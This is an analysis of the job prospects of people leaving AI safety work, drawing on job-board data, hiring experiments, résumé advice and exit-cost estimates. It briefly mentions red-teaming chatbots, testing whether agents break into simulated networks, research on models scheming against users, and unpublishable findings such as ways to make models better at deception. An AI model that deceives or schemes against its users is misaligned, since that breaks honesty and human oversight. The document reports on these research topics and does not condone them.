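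80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with social impact, runs a job board that tags each posting with the main skills it requires. Between March 2023 and March 2026, the board carried 3,654 postings in AI safety and security. The most common tags were research (43%), policy (24%) and software engineering (21%), but the mix varied a lot by type of employer. Shares in this table can add up to more than 100% because a posting can have several tags.

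| Type of employer | Postings | Most common skills |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 645 | Information security 48.7%, software engineering 39.2%, research 37.1% |
| Nonprofits | 440 | Research 46.6%, policy 30%, outreach 21% |
| Public institutions | 386 | Policy 54.9%, research 48.2%, software engineering 23.6% |
| Universities | 229 | Research 85.6%, policy 22.3%, information security 19.7% |

Someone can be good at work that AI safety nonprofits often need and still have few of the skills AI companies advertise for. Outreach appeared in about a fifth of nonprofit postings but was not among the skills commonly listed in AI companies' postings. Only 14% of the companies' postings listed policy skills, and 6.5% listed operations skills.

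None of this measures mainstream demand. 80,000 Hours lists jobs it thinks could do a lot of good, so an ordinary sales job at Google or a software job at a bank would not normally appear. The board is a particularly misleading guide to what AI companies want overall. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, examined all the companies' open roles in early March 2026. Sales and related work made up 31% of openings at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI. Research made up 12% at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, compared with 37.1% on the 80,000 Hours board.

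*Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita, 2026) used a trained program to find American job postings for people who help build AI systems, as opposed to people who only use them. It counted 331,445 in 2025, or about 0.8% of all American job postings. The 80,000 Hours board averaged about 1,200 AI safety and security postings a year from several countries, so American employers advertised roughly 270 AI development jobs for each job on the board. A technical person could therefore have more options in AI development than in AI safety, even with a lower chance of getting any given job.

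Nearly 45% of the AI development postings since 2010 were for data scientists, data engineers, software developers and machine-learning engineers. The specialized skills that Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita searched for include using PyTorch and benchmarking models, both of which are common in safety evaluations. But a count of postings doesn't show how many people applied for each one, or how employers treated applicants from organizations they didn't know.

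### A rating for each kind of work

The next table rates how well each kind of AI safety work prepares someone for ordinary jobs at four types of employer. Ordinary jobs exclude those on safety teams at frontier AI companies and those at government bodies that recruit people to work on AI safety. The ratings are rough estimates based on how much the tasks overlap and what employers advertise for, not on hiring rates. They assume that the person did good work and that the employer can tell.

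| Kind of work | Frontier AI companies | Other technology firms | Universities | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations and red-teaming | Strong | Fair to strong | Fair | Fair |
| Machine-learning engineering | Strong | Strong | Fair | Fair |
| Interpretability | Fair | Fair | Strong with peer-reviewed papers | Weak |
| Theory | Weak | Weak | Strong with peer-reviewed papers | Weak |
| Policy research | Fair | Weak | Fair | Strong |
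| Operations | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Field-building | Weak to fair | Weak to fair | Fair | Weak to fair |

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a neural network. Field-building means bringing people into AI safety, for example by running courses or fellowships.

### Frontier AI companies

Few of the vacancies at frontier AI companies are in research. In March 2026, OpenAI's 21 openings in chip development made up 3% of its list, which implies about 700 openings in total and only about 50 in research. People who want to leave safety work but stay in frontier AI will find most vacancies in engineering, sales and other business roles.

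Of the people working in AI safety, evaluations engineers probably do the work most similar to jobs at outside employers. To test an AI agent, an engineer writes a task, builds a simulated computer system for the agent to work in, and writes code to score the result. Denain and Hutcheson found Anthropic hiring for several roles that involve building similar environments in which models learn new abilities, and OpenAI was hiring researchers to train models with simulators. The engineering is much the same, but the purpose is to make models more capable. Some people joined AI safety to avoid doing that, so they might refuse these jobs even if they had a good chance of getting them.

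Machine-learning engineers can apply for ordinary engineering jobs at these companies. Interpretability researchers have more difficulty making their case outside the safety teams. They know how to train models and analyze how they work, but a product team may have no use for their findings. A theorist who rarely writes code would have even less to offer most teams.

Information security was the most common skill in AI companies' postings on the 80,000 Hours board, and a fifth of these postings combined it with software engineering. Red-teamers have some of the relevant experience, but someone who has only gotten chatbots to give dangerous instructions may need more training before they can protect a company's servers.

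Some of the companies' fastest-growing roles involve helping customers use AI. Between early 2025 and early 2026, such roles rose from 5% to 11% of openings at Anthropic and from 11% to 17% at OpenAI. They combine technical knowledge with teaching and persuasion, so a field-builder who has taught programming courses might do well in them, while one who has mostly organized events would be a weaker candidate.

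For policy roles, employers seem to value government experience highly. OpenAI hired Dean Ball, the architect of President Trump's AI Action Plan, to lead a new policy team (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*). Few people at small think tanks have a comparable record. OpenAI and Anthropic were also each advertising ten sales jobs aimed at government customers, which might suit a policy researcher who understands how public bodies make decisions and is willing to work in sales.

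Joe Carlsmith's move from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic is a well-documented case of someone leaving the field's nonprofits for a frontier company. He joined Open Philanthropy full-time in early 2019 and came to lead a team that studied, among other things, how soon powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. Carlsmith (2025) explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that his new job was to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. This shows that years of research without much engineering can lead to a job at a frontier company. But the job was close to his old subject, and Anthropic was already familiar with Open Philanthropy.

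Safety hires are also becoming harder to identify. In July 2026, OpenAI merged its safety and research groups under one vice-president (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). Safety researchers there may now find it easier to move into other research without changing employer. The merger also makes it harder to distinguish, as Clay did, between former fellows on safety teams and those elsewhere in a frontier company.

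### Other technology firms

Technology firms that don't train frontier models usually want people who can build and run their products. Machine-learning engineers from AI safety organizations have the advantage of a standard job title, which lets recruiters guess fairly well what they did, even without recognizing the employer. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita found that 94% of postings for machine-learning engineers involved developing AI systems, compared with 52% of postings for data scientists. The work is harder to infer from the title "data scientist", and harder still from "alignment researcher".

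Job titles can also be misleading. The 6% of machine-learning engineering postings that didn't count as AI development included jobs like building mapping software with sensor data. A firm hiring for such a job may care more about an applicant's ordinary software skills than about knowledge of AI. Many engineers at AI safety nonprofits spend much of their time on ordinary software, such as data pipelines and internal tools, and could apply for these jobs.

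Evaluations work should appeal to firms that build products on other companies' models, because they need to know whether the product works and how customers might misuse it. Such a firm is likely to care about wrong answers and leaked customer data rather than whether a model could help someone make a bioweapon, so an engineer from an AI safety organization would be using familiar methods to look for different problems. A firm that only buys finished software may leave the testing to its supplier and have no such job.

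Interpretability work is less directly useful. Interpretability researchers have usually trained networks, written a lot of PyTorch and analysed large amounts of data. A technology firm could use these skills, but it may worry that the applicant wants to keep doing research. Firms may have the same worry about theorists, who also have less code to show. Theorists' best mainstream options are probably employers that value mathematics for its own sake or can retrain people quickly, such as quantitative trading firms.

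People without technical skills can work in AI development. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita included project managers if their work contributed directly to building an AI system. They also counted business analysts who helped a data science team develop a product, but not those who built dashboards and had only a general understanding of machine learning. An operations manager who kept a machine-learning project on schedule could make a similar case to a technology firm. One who ran an office and its payroll would be applying for general administrative jobs, where the employer may ask whether they have worked at a larger scale.

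Policy researchers have fewer obvious job options at an ordinary technology firm. Large firms employ people to track regulation, handle compliance and limit the misuse of their products, but these jobs require knowledge of current law and a company's day-to-day decisions. A researcher at a small think tank may have spent years on rules that no country has adopted. A field-builder could try recruitment or staff training, which involve some of the same tasks as running a fellowship.

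### Universities

How much universities value AI safety work depends heavily on publications. Applicants for academic posts have to persuade researchers who may know the subject well and dislike how the AI safety field approaches it.

David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe" until quite recently. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compares their wariness to how people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. Transformer isn't hostile to AI safety, since it gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, which also funds much of the field.

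Part of the problem is where AI safety researchers publish. Many put their work on LessWrong, a discussion forum, or on sites that host papers before peer review. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, points out that even the fastest conferences take about three months, a long time in a field where models change quickly. Machine-learning researchers outside AI safety also post papers early, but many submit them to conferences too.

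In 2023, Krueger described why AI safety researchers outside universities told him they didn't write machine-learning papers. They were already working with the people they wanted to reach, didn't know how to write such papers, or were too busy and didn't want to. The second reason would worry an academic hiring committee most, because writing papers is a large part of the job.

Some researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, say that newcomers to interpretability ignore the mainstream literature and rediscover existing methods. Another group of researchers compared studies of whether models scheme against their users to research on ape language 50 years ago, when enthusiastic scientists read too much into the animals' behaviour. Applicants who have worked on either subject may have to show a committee that they know these objections and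 have dealt with them.

Academic interest in AI safety has grown quickly. Saphra calls it a "super, super hot topic" and says universities have plenty of students who want to study it. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years. Student demand for supervisors has pushed some established language researchers towards interpretability. A department that wants to attract students may now see a job applicant's AI safety work as an advantage. This interest may fade, though, and Google DeepMind has already pulled back from some of its interpretability work.

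A university that expects its staff to win government grants could reasonably hesitate to hire a professor who works on alignment, even if students are interested in the subject. American federal agencies have funded little alignment research, according to Transformer, so such a professor may depend on the same few donors as AI safety nonprofits. A researcher who can describe their alignment work as computer security or software testing might have more funders to approach.

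The standard also depends on the position. One good project and a letter from a mentor who is a professor could be enough for a doctoral place, and a fellowship can provide both. A committee hiring for a permanent academic job will probably expect a series of peer-reviewed papers. Theoretical work could count for more in academia than with any other employer, since departments of mathematics, philosophy and computer science reward proofs and careful arguments. But most committees would still see a theorist who has published only on a forum as having no publications.

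Universities value evaluations and engineering work mainly when it leads to papers, although large research groups also employ engineers. Policy researchers can apply to schools of public policy and to university research centres, where a think-tank report is probably worth less than a journal article. Universities also need people to run programmes and events, so operations staff and field-builders can apply for administrative jobs that don't require publications.

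### Governments

Outside the UK AI Security Institute, governments mostly advertise for policy work. The institute accounted for 215 of the 386 public-sector postings on the 80,000 Hours board. Of the other 171, about 75% listed policy skills and only about 12% listed software engineering, compared with 33% at the institute. The board left out most ordinary government jobs, including most technology jobs, so the true demand for engineers is certainly larger. Even so, a policy researcher seems a much closer match for the typical government posting than an engineer does.

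The AI Security Institute asks for more in its job advertisements than the field's informal habits would suggest. For one red-team post, it looked for a record of peer-reviewed papers at leading machine-learning conferences or journals, practical research on language models, and clean, well-documented research code. Another post, *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, was open to junior applicants but required at least one substantial project in AI safety, security or alignment that involved serious engineering. A good fellowship project might meet that requirement.

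The institute's advertisements show a feature of British government hiring that could help people from unfamiliar organizations, although the institute itself isn't a mainstream employer. The Civil Service Commission's rules required the red-team advertisement to list all the interview criteria. If interviewers score each applicant against a published list, the name of the applicant's employer should matter less than it does to a recruiter skimming résumés. Applicants still have to give evidence for each criterion, which is easier after leading a team or delivering a project than after two years of reading.

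Interpretability and theory have little connection with most government jobs outside specialist institutes. Evaluators and red-teamers could apply to cybersecurity or defence bodies, but these may require security clearance, which can depend on nationality and contacts as well as skills. Operations staff would compete with people who already know government rules on spending and procurement. Field-builders' experience of training and recruitment is relevant to some civil service jobs, but many other people have it too.

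In Britain, work at the AI Security Institute has led to senior AI roles elsewhere in government. In August 2025, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also became the prime minister's adviser on AI, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Its founding director, Oliver Ilott, became interim director general for AI at the department that houses the institute. The institute replaced him with the former head of AI at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. These are all senior people whose new jobs also concern AI, so their careers are little evidence of how employers would view a junior analyst who wants to move to health policy.

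American government jobs in AI safety have been less secure. Fortune (2025) reported that in February 2025, when the administration was planning large staff cuts, most employees of the US AI Safety Institute were still on probation and so especially easy to dismiss. In November 2026 its successor had no permanent head, had a budget of $10 million, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Someone who takes a job there to build a public record may have less to show than they hoped.

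### Do links to effective altruism or AI safety help or hurt?

Within AI safety, links to effective altruism help job candidates. The movement's donors fund many of the field's nonprofits and training programmes, and Transformer notes that METR has hired people from several organizations connected with the movement. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take on someone he already knew. Frontier AI companies employ many people from the same circles, so their safety teams are unlikely to find the link strange.

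At an ordinary company, AI safety experience could help or hurt an applicant. Most recruiters may have no view of effective altruism. Some will associate "AI safety" with careful testing, and others with people who want to stop the company from using AI. More recruiters now have some opinion about AI safety. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge in public attention to AI risk in September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher resigned over fears of human extinction and the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. A recruiter who read that news will need less explanation of what an AI safety nonprofit does, but may also wonder whether an applicant from one would resign in public.

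The British government seems comfortable with such backgrounds, at least when people bring technical expertise. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes an institute staffed by former employees of OpenAI and Google. Because these are well-known frontier companies, people from small nonprofits can't assume they would be equally welcome.

In Washington, the clearest case of a candidate's background counting against him involved work at an AI company. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute. It replaced him within days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a department official thanked Burns and said only that the department had decided to move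 in a different direction. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reports that he was replaced because the White House had realized he used to work for Anthropic.

The second account is plausible because the company was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models. The job went to Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*).

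Burns's removal doesn't show that the Trump administration rejects everyone from AI safety. The Commerce Department had chosen him, and it must have known his technical record. Paul Christiano was still the centre's head of safety after the administration renamed it in June 2025, though he founded a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and has much closer ties to the field's small organizations than most applicants would. A director is also a more political choice than a junior analyst, and newspapers don't usually report on analysts' former employers.

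American conservatives also disagree with one another about AI safety. In May 2026 the government expanded its testing of frontier models, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes as a sharp change from its earlier approach. Budd, a Republican senator, praised the "informed experts" at the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation in his *CAISI Letter* (2026) and called for more of their research. Yet by September, according to Curi and Caputo's *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (2026), Trump's allies were trying to make Anthropic's chief executive the face of AI "doomerism". Employers in Washington might therefore welcome someone who has tested models for security risks but not someone who has campaigned for a pause.

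These cases don't show the separate effects of links to effective altruism, to Anthropic and to AI safety in general. The political value of any of these links can also change within a few years. The American centre opened under President Biden in 2023 with "safety" in its name and dropped the word in 2025. By late 2026 it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Someone who joined a nonprofit in 2023 because it worked closely with the government could be applying for jobs three years later under an administration that saw the connection differently.

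## What makes the work easier for outsiders to judge?

Applicants can offer better evidence of what they did, even though they can't control what a recruiter thinks of AI safety. In the formula for a recruiter's estimate, checkable details reduce the noise, and a familiar name, such as that of a university that hosted the project, raises the group average. Researchers have tested both kinds of evidence in other labour markets, mostly on people in low-paid jobs.

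### Ratings that every employer can see

oDesk, a website for hiring remote freelancers, required employers to rate each worker publicly when a job ended. For *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, Pallais (2013) invited data-entry workers there to apply for jobs of about ten hours. From the 3,767 who applied at $3 an hour or less, she chose 952 at random. Half were to get a rating from one to five and a vague comment. The other half were to get the same kind of rating and, if they scored at least four, a comment on their speed, accuracy, punctuality and how well they followed instructions.

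Among people who had never had a job on the site, 30% of those in the vague-comment group found more work in the next two months, compared with 12% of those she didn't choose. The vague-comment group earned $27 on average, and those she didn't choose earned $10. Detailed comments added little for these newcomers, but they helped workers who already had a record on the site. Of these workers, 69% found work after a detailed comment and earned $187 on average, compared with 53% and $101 after a vague one.

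Adding a job to a worker's profile made no difference until the rating appeared beside it. That is discouraging for anyone whose résumé gives only an unfamiliar employer, a title and dates. Revealing that a well-rated worker had missed the deadline cut their earnings by $35 over two months, while revealing that they had met it added $24. Poor marks for speed or accuracy had no clear effect, perhaps because employers saw the deadline result first and usually had to click to read the rest.

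The oDesk experiment is good evidence that information about performance helps unknown workers, but a research engineer shouldn't expect their earnings to triple. Every employer on oDesk saw the same ratings on the same scale, and a bad hire cost them very little. A bank has no such scale for AI safety researchers, and a bad hire could cost it much more.

### Reference letters and certificates

Abel, Burger and Piraino (2020), in *The Value of Reference Letters*, tested something closer to an ordinary job application. They gave young, unemployed South Africans a reference letter form on which a former employer could rate their skills. They sent 2,050 applications to real vacancies, some with the completed letter and some without. Employers responded to 6.7% of the applications that included a letter and 4.2% of those that didn't. The interview request rate rose from 2.4% to 3.9%, though that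 result is less certain. The letters also helped employers pick out the applicants who had scored higher on an aptitude test, even though the employers hadn't seen the scores.

Women accounted for the whole increase in responses. In a second trial, Abel and colleagues encouraged some job seekers to get a letter. Three months later, the employment rate among the women they had encouraged was 5.9 percentage points higher than the 11.7% rate among other women. Men saw no benefit.

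The employers presumably didn't know most of the people who signed the letters, so a referee doesn't need to be famous to be useful. A well-known alignment researcher might impress a machine-learning team, but an insurance company may learn more from an unknown supervisor who describes the work precisely. Letters with the top mark in every category didn't help, apparently because employers doubted them, even though the people who received them did best on the aptitude test.

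In *Job Search and Hiring with Limited Information about Workseekers' Skills* (2022), Carranza, Garlick and colleagues tested 6,891 young people in Johannesburg on skills such as numeracy and communication. Some received certificates showing their name, identity number and results, and the logos of the World Bank and a well-known South African employment organization. Over the next three to four months, their employment rate was 17% higher than among people who received nothing, and their weekly earnings were 34% higher. Others received the same kind of results without the logos or their name, and their employment didn't rise.

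That comparison comes closest to testing whether it helps to borrow a familiar name from a university, a government body or a respected conference. It isn't a clean test, because the plain certificates also lacked proof of whose results they showed. The benefit was larger for people without a degree or work experience, so it would probably be smaller for AI safety researchers, many of whom have strong degrees. In a separate trial, an application with a certificate was 11% more likely to get an interview when it was the only one of the researchers' applications for that vacancy to include one, but this advantage disappeared as more of the applications included certificates.

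A host's name may help only for a while. On oDesk, new workers could join agencies run by established freelancers, who vouched for them in return for a share of their pay. According to Pallais, Stanton and Thomas found that agency members were much more likely to get a first job, but that membership no longer helped once clients could see a worker's own ratings. A university affiliation might similarly help most when a grantee has no other evidence of their ability.

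Peer review also makes an applicant more credible, because people outside the organization have judged the work. It helps most with employers who read papers, such as universities and the AI Security Institute. A bank's recruiter may not know which conferences are selective, and no experiment seems to have tested how such recruiters respond to a published paper.

### Work tests

Employers can test applicants themselves instead of relying on other people's judgements. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares how well different hiring methods predict job performance. It argues that earlier researchers overstated many of the correlations between hiring methods and performance by applying a statistical correction to studies that didn't need it. In this table, 0 means that a method doesn't predict performance at all and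 1 means that it predicts it perfectly.

| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Work samples, in which applicants do part of the job, predict performance far better than years of experience do. An employer who rejects someone because a fellowship "doesn't count" towards a three-year minimum is relying on one of the weakest predictors. But work samples are much less accurate than the test in the earlier example, which closed most of the gap between two applicants with records of 80. A work sample's correlation with performance is 0.33, so an equally good score would narrow the gap only from 8.3 points to about 7.3. Employers predict performance better when they combine methods.

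These figures are averages, and results vary between workplaces, particularly for structured interviews. Sackett and colleagues also point out that work-sample tests don't suit entry-level jobs where people learn the skills after they are hired. These tests suit an experienced engineer leaving an AI safety nonprofit better than a policy graduate joining a consultancy's training scheme. The engineer still has to reach the test, so an employer who sets one before reading résumés is especially worth applying to.

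### Public code

Published code is a work sample that employers can look at before deciding whom to interview. *The Open Source Resume* (Saha, D'Andria and Menezes, 2025) asked 20 hiring managers at American technology companies what open-source work would make them regret not interviewing a student. (Open-source software is code that anyone may read, use and improve.) The managers typically wanted to see 6 to 10 problems of varying difficulty solved in an existing project. Some also asked for two examples of the student receiving criticism and acting on it. All 20 signed agreements to interview at least three students who met their standards, which makes their answers more believable than those in an ordinary survey. But some were from companies that already worked with the researchers' training programme, and the study doesn't report whether anyone was hired.

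Managers may look at public code only briefly. According to *A Lot of Talk and a Badge* (2023), earlier interviews by Marlow and Dabbish found that employers trusted GitHub activity more than a list of skills, but checked only what they could verify quickly. This fits the oDesk result about the first line of a comment. So a repository should open with a short explanation of what the code does and who uses it.

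The number of people using a tool is easy to check but is a poor measure of its maker's ability. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, studied 908,417 people who had contributed to published software packages. Even after five years, 63% of their contributions were to projects that no other package depended on. Some people's work did consistently better than others', but a lasting personal factor explained only about a fifth of this persistence. Most of the rest looked like momentum, where one success temporarily helps the next. If two companies use an evaluation tool, that is good evidence that it works, but a tool with no users may be just as well made.

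### Rewriting one résumé entry

Consider an invented entry:

> Senior Research Fellow, Fernhill AI Safety, 2024–2026. Worked to ensure that advanced AI benefits humanity. Led cutting-edge research on AI evaluations.

A recruiter learns the organization's mission but almost nothing about the job. The same two years could look like this:

| Part | New wording | What it tells a recruiter |
|---|---|---|
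| Title and employer | Senior Research Fellow (research engineer), Fernhill AI Safety, a nine-person nonprofit that tests AI models, March 2024 to February 2026 | The person's occupation, the size of the organization, and that the job lasted two full years |
| Task | Built automated tests of whether AI agents can break into simulated company networks | The person has done software and security work, which many firms need |
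| Scale | Ran 40 tests about 25,000 times on six models | The system had to work reliably and was more than a demonstration |
| Method | Used Python and Docker on 30 cloud servers; a second engineer reviewed all the code | The person knows familiar tools and is used to criticism |
| Result | Cut the cost of a full run from $9,000 to $3,600; two outside companies now use the tests | The work saved money, and people outside the organization found it useful |
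| Contact | Name and email address of the head of engineering, who supervised the work | Somebody can confirm the claims, so exaggerating would be risky |

The applicant keeps the official title because a former employer would contradict a different one. The description in brackets names a standard occupation that the recruiter can compare with the vacancy. Someone applying to a software company might put the cost saving first, while someone applying to test a bank's AI systems might start with the task.

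Better prose alone won't do much. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com. Before AI writing tools spread, an application that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a freelancer's chances as much as bidding $26 less. Afterwards, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted whether the freelancer would complete the job. An AI tool can still help the person using it. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that access to one increased callbacks on the same site. But *Labor market signals* (2026) found that AI improved cover letters without bringing more interviews, because the improvements were mostly in standard passages that recruiters cared less about.

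A language model can also easily invent a figure like "25,000 runs". The figures in the new entry are better evidence than the old slogan mainly because the head of engineering can confirm them.

### When visible work displaces useful work

Trying to impress outsiders can take time from research and affect which project someone picks. *Career Concerns As Public Good* (Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck, 2024) followed about 22,900 software developers who moved, roughly a third of them for a job. While looking for work, those who moved for a job did about 12% more open-source work than expected from the pattern among the other movers. The extra work went largely to projects that raised their visibility or used well-paid programming languages. Other developers bookmarked and copied these projects less often, which suggests the projects were less useful. People who moved to big technology companies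 did not show this increase, perhaps because those companies rely more on their own tests.

Someone in AI safety could face a similar choice between a benchmark that will attract attention and a slow investigation of an unfashionable risk. The AI Safety Camp participant who kept a project from becoming too mathematical was thinking partly of a future job search. The most useful result may also be something nobody should publish, such as a way to make models better at deception or an unfixed flaw in a company's safeguards. The researcher can then describe the task, scale and method without revealing the finding, and agree on the wording with a supervisor who is willing to confirm it.

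Many researchers would say that much of the effort spent making work easier for outsiders to judge improves the research. Reviewers from outside the field can catch mistakes that colleagues share, and may know of older work that the researcher has missed. Clean, documented code lets other people rerun an experiment and saves the next researcher from rewriting the code. Two weeks spent on this would take up a sixth of a 12-week fellowship, but not all of that time would be lost to safety research.

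The reply is convincing when it concerns how people document a project they would have done anyway, but much weaker when they choose a less useful project because it will look better to a recruiter. Good documentation is nearly always worth the time, but appearance should decide between projects only when they seem about equally useful. It is unknown how often appearance already decides which projects people in AI safety choose.

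### What organizations and funders could do

Some AI safety organizations already have practices that could help outsiders judge the work. IAPS has separate grades for its researchers, though an outsider would need to know what each grade requires. A MATS fellow's mentor or research manager could act as a referee, and BlueDot could turn its grantees' reports into one-page evaluations with little extra work. It isn't clear whether any fellowship or funder routinely writes evaluations for employers outside the field.

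Such an evaluation should include the details that ordinary references often leave out. When Abel and colleagues examined 30 reference letters that South African job seekers already had, only 48% gave the person's position, 38% their responsibilities and 56% any contact details. The branded certificates also directed employers to a website that explained the tests. A fellowship could similarly publish how many people applied, how many it accepted and what it expected of its fellows.

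Honest evaluations would be harder to get. Programmes want their alumni to succeed, so they have a reason to praise them all, but employers ignore praise that everybody gets. Before the oDesk experiment, 64% of low-paid data-entry workers had a perfect rating. Honest evaluations would also hurt some fellows, just as the experiment's detailed comments hurt workers who had missed their deadline. If fellows could choose whether to share their evaluations, employers who knew about the system might assume the worst of anyone who didn't.

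Funders that close, like the Long-Term Future Fund, could name someone to confirm grants years later. Small organizations that close could leave a similar contact.

People leaving a job or fellowship can ask for a written reference while their supervisor still remembers the details. In South Africa, 86% of job seekers without a reference letter said they had never asked for one. Of those who later tried to get one, only 4% said they failed because the employer refused.

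## What does it cost to leave after several years?

Someone with good references and well-documented work can still lose money by leaving AI safety for a mainstream employer. They may search for months, start at a lower grade than other people their age and take years to catch up. Their exit cost is the income they lose in these ways, not counting any pay they gave up while working at the nonprofit.

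Nobody has measured this cost for AI safety, so this example is invented. A researcher leaves a small nonprofit after four years. If they had spent those years at ordinary companies, they would now earn $125,000 a year. They spend four months looking for work without pay, which costs them $41,700 at that salary. Their new job pays $100,000, and the $25,000 gap narrows by $5,000 a year as the employer learns how good they are. Over five years, the gap costs them $75,000. The total loss is about $117,000, or a little over 11 months of the higher salary.

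Nearly two-thirds of that comes from the pay gap, so the total depends heavily on how fast the gap closes. If the gap narrowed by only $2,500 a year, it would last ten years and cost $137,500, bringing the total to about $179,000.

### Which losses grow with time

Outdated skills, a narrow network and small savings can all raise the cost of leaving by lengthening the job search or lowering the pay that follows. Adding them to the total separately would count the same loss twice.

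The loss of seniority usually grows with each year in the field. If an employer counts each year at an unfamiliar nonprofit as half a year, someone who leaves after two years is one year behind, and someone who leaves after six is three years behind. By then their former classmates may be managing teams. General skills also fade if a person stops using them. A theorist who last worked on a large program six years ago may have a lot to relearn, unlike an engineer whose colleagues review their code every week.

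Staying for several years could make a later job search longer or shorter. After six years, a person may have published papers and have several supervisors who can vouch for them, which should help with the first screen. But they are probably applying for more senior jobs, which are scarcer, and employers may see them as suited to only one kind of work. In the first years, nearly all their professional contacts may work in AI safety, but some will later move to technology firms and can refer them for jobs there.

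Savings depend on pay as well as time. An engineer on METR's advertised salary could save more in a year than most grantees could in five. For someone who spends $5,000 a month, $10,000 lasts two months and $40,000 lasts eight. Eight months is long enough to turn down a poor first offer. Richard Möhn had no funding left, so he couldn't do that.

The next table applies these ideas to an engineer and a theorist who both move into software. The figures are again invented. Each person would otherwise earn $125,000, and each pay gap narrows by $5,000 a year.

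| Person | Search | First-year pay gap | Cost of search | Cost of pay gap | Exit cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer, after 2 years | 2 months | $5,000 | $20,800 | $5,000 | $26,000 |
| Engineer, after 6 years | 3 months | $15,000 | $31,300 | $30,000 | $61,000 |
| Theorist, after 2 years | 5 months | $15,000 | $52,100 | $30,000 | $82,000 |
| Theorist, after 6 years | 7 months | $35,000 | $72,900 | $140,000 | $213,000 |

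The six-year theorist loses the most because a gap of $35,000 takes seven years to close. The first-year gaps after six years are 12% and 28% of salary. Those are close to Gathmann and Schönberg's estimates for graduates who lost a job after ten years in one occupation, so the table may exaggerate the cost of a six-year stay. But their estimates don't include any doubts a recruiter might have about an unknown employer. A theorist with a good list of peer-reviewed papers could avoid most of the cost by moving to a university.

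### Leaving by choice and being forced out

All four people in the table are unpaid while they look for work. Someone who leaves by choice can look while still employed and stay until a good offer comes. That would halve the six-year engineer's cost to $30,000 and cut the six-year theorist's to $140,000. Someone leaving by choice might also wait until a paper is out or technology firms are hiring again.

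People who lose a job or a grant often can't do either, and the time they spend out of work can hurt them for years, as happened to Danish start-up employees. Similarly, in American records, workers who found a new job almost immediately after a mass layoff lost no earnings on average, while those who spent a long time out of work still had large losses six years later. Some of this difference must reflect who gets hired quickly, since strong applicants with good contacts would have done better anyway.

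### When funders and organizations close

The field's largest sudden loss of funding came on November 11, 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had provided most of the money for the FTX Future Fund, which started that February and paid for many kinds of work on humanity's long-term prospects, including AI safety. The fund had awarded $160 million by September 1, according to Fortune (2022). The fund's staff resigned the day FTX filed and warned grantees that it would probably not honour its commitments.

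*Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023) describes the case of Korbinian Kettnaker, who had begun a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge that October, counting on a $158,000 grant that the FTX fund hadn't yet paid. His college gave him until January 31 to find other money. He couldn't, so he asked to put his place on hold and left the next day. A Cambridge degree would have helped him with recruiters much more than four months of an unfinished doctorate.

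Grantees who had already received their money faced the risk of having to return it. Under American law, a court can order people to return payments made in the 90 days before a bankruptcy filing, and FTX had two years to bring such claims. One person with a grant of more than $150,000 told Howcroft they were trying to give it back. By April 2023, none of the recipients who had spoken to the bankruptcy lawyer Mark Felger had received a formal demand. But while a claim was possible, a cautious grantee couldn't rely on the money as savings during a job search.

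Open Philanthropy invited affected FTX Future Fund grantees to apply for funding, but judged them by the same standard as other applicants. According to its records, it later recommended $753,162 for individuals' career transitions, which would cover about 12 grants of the average size BlueDot now makes. High Impact Professionals' *A job matching service for affected FTXFF grantees* (2022) offered to pass people's details to organizations that were hiring. Asked five months later how many had found jobs, the organizers said they didn't know. The service aimed to place people in "high-impact" roles, so even a good result would have revealed little about how banks or software companies view this kind of experience.

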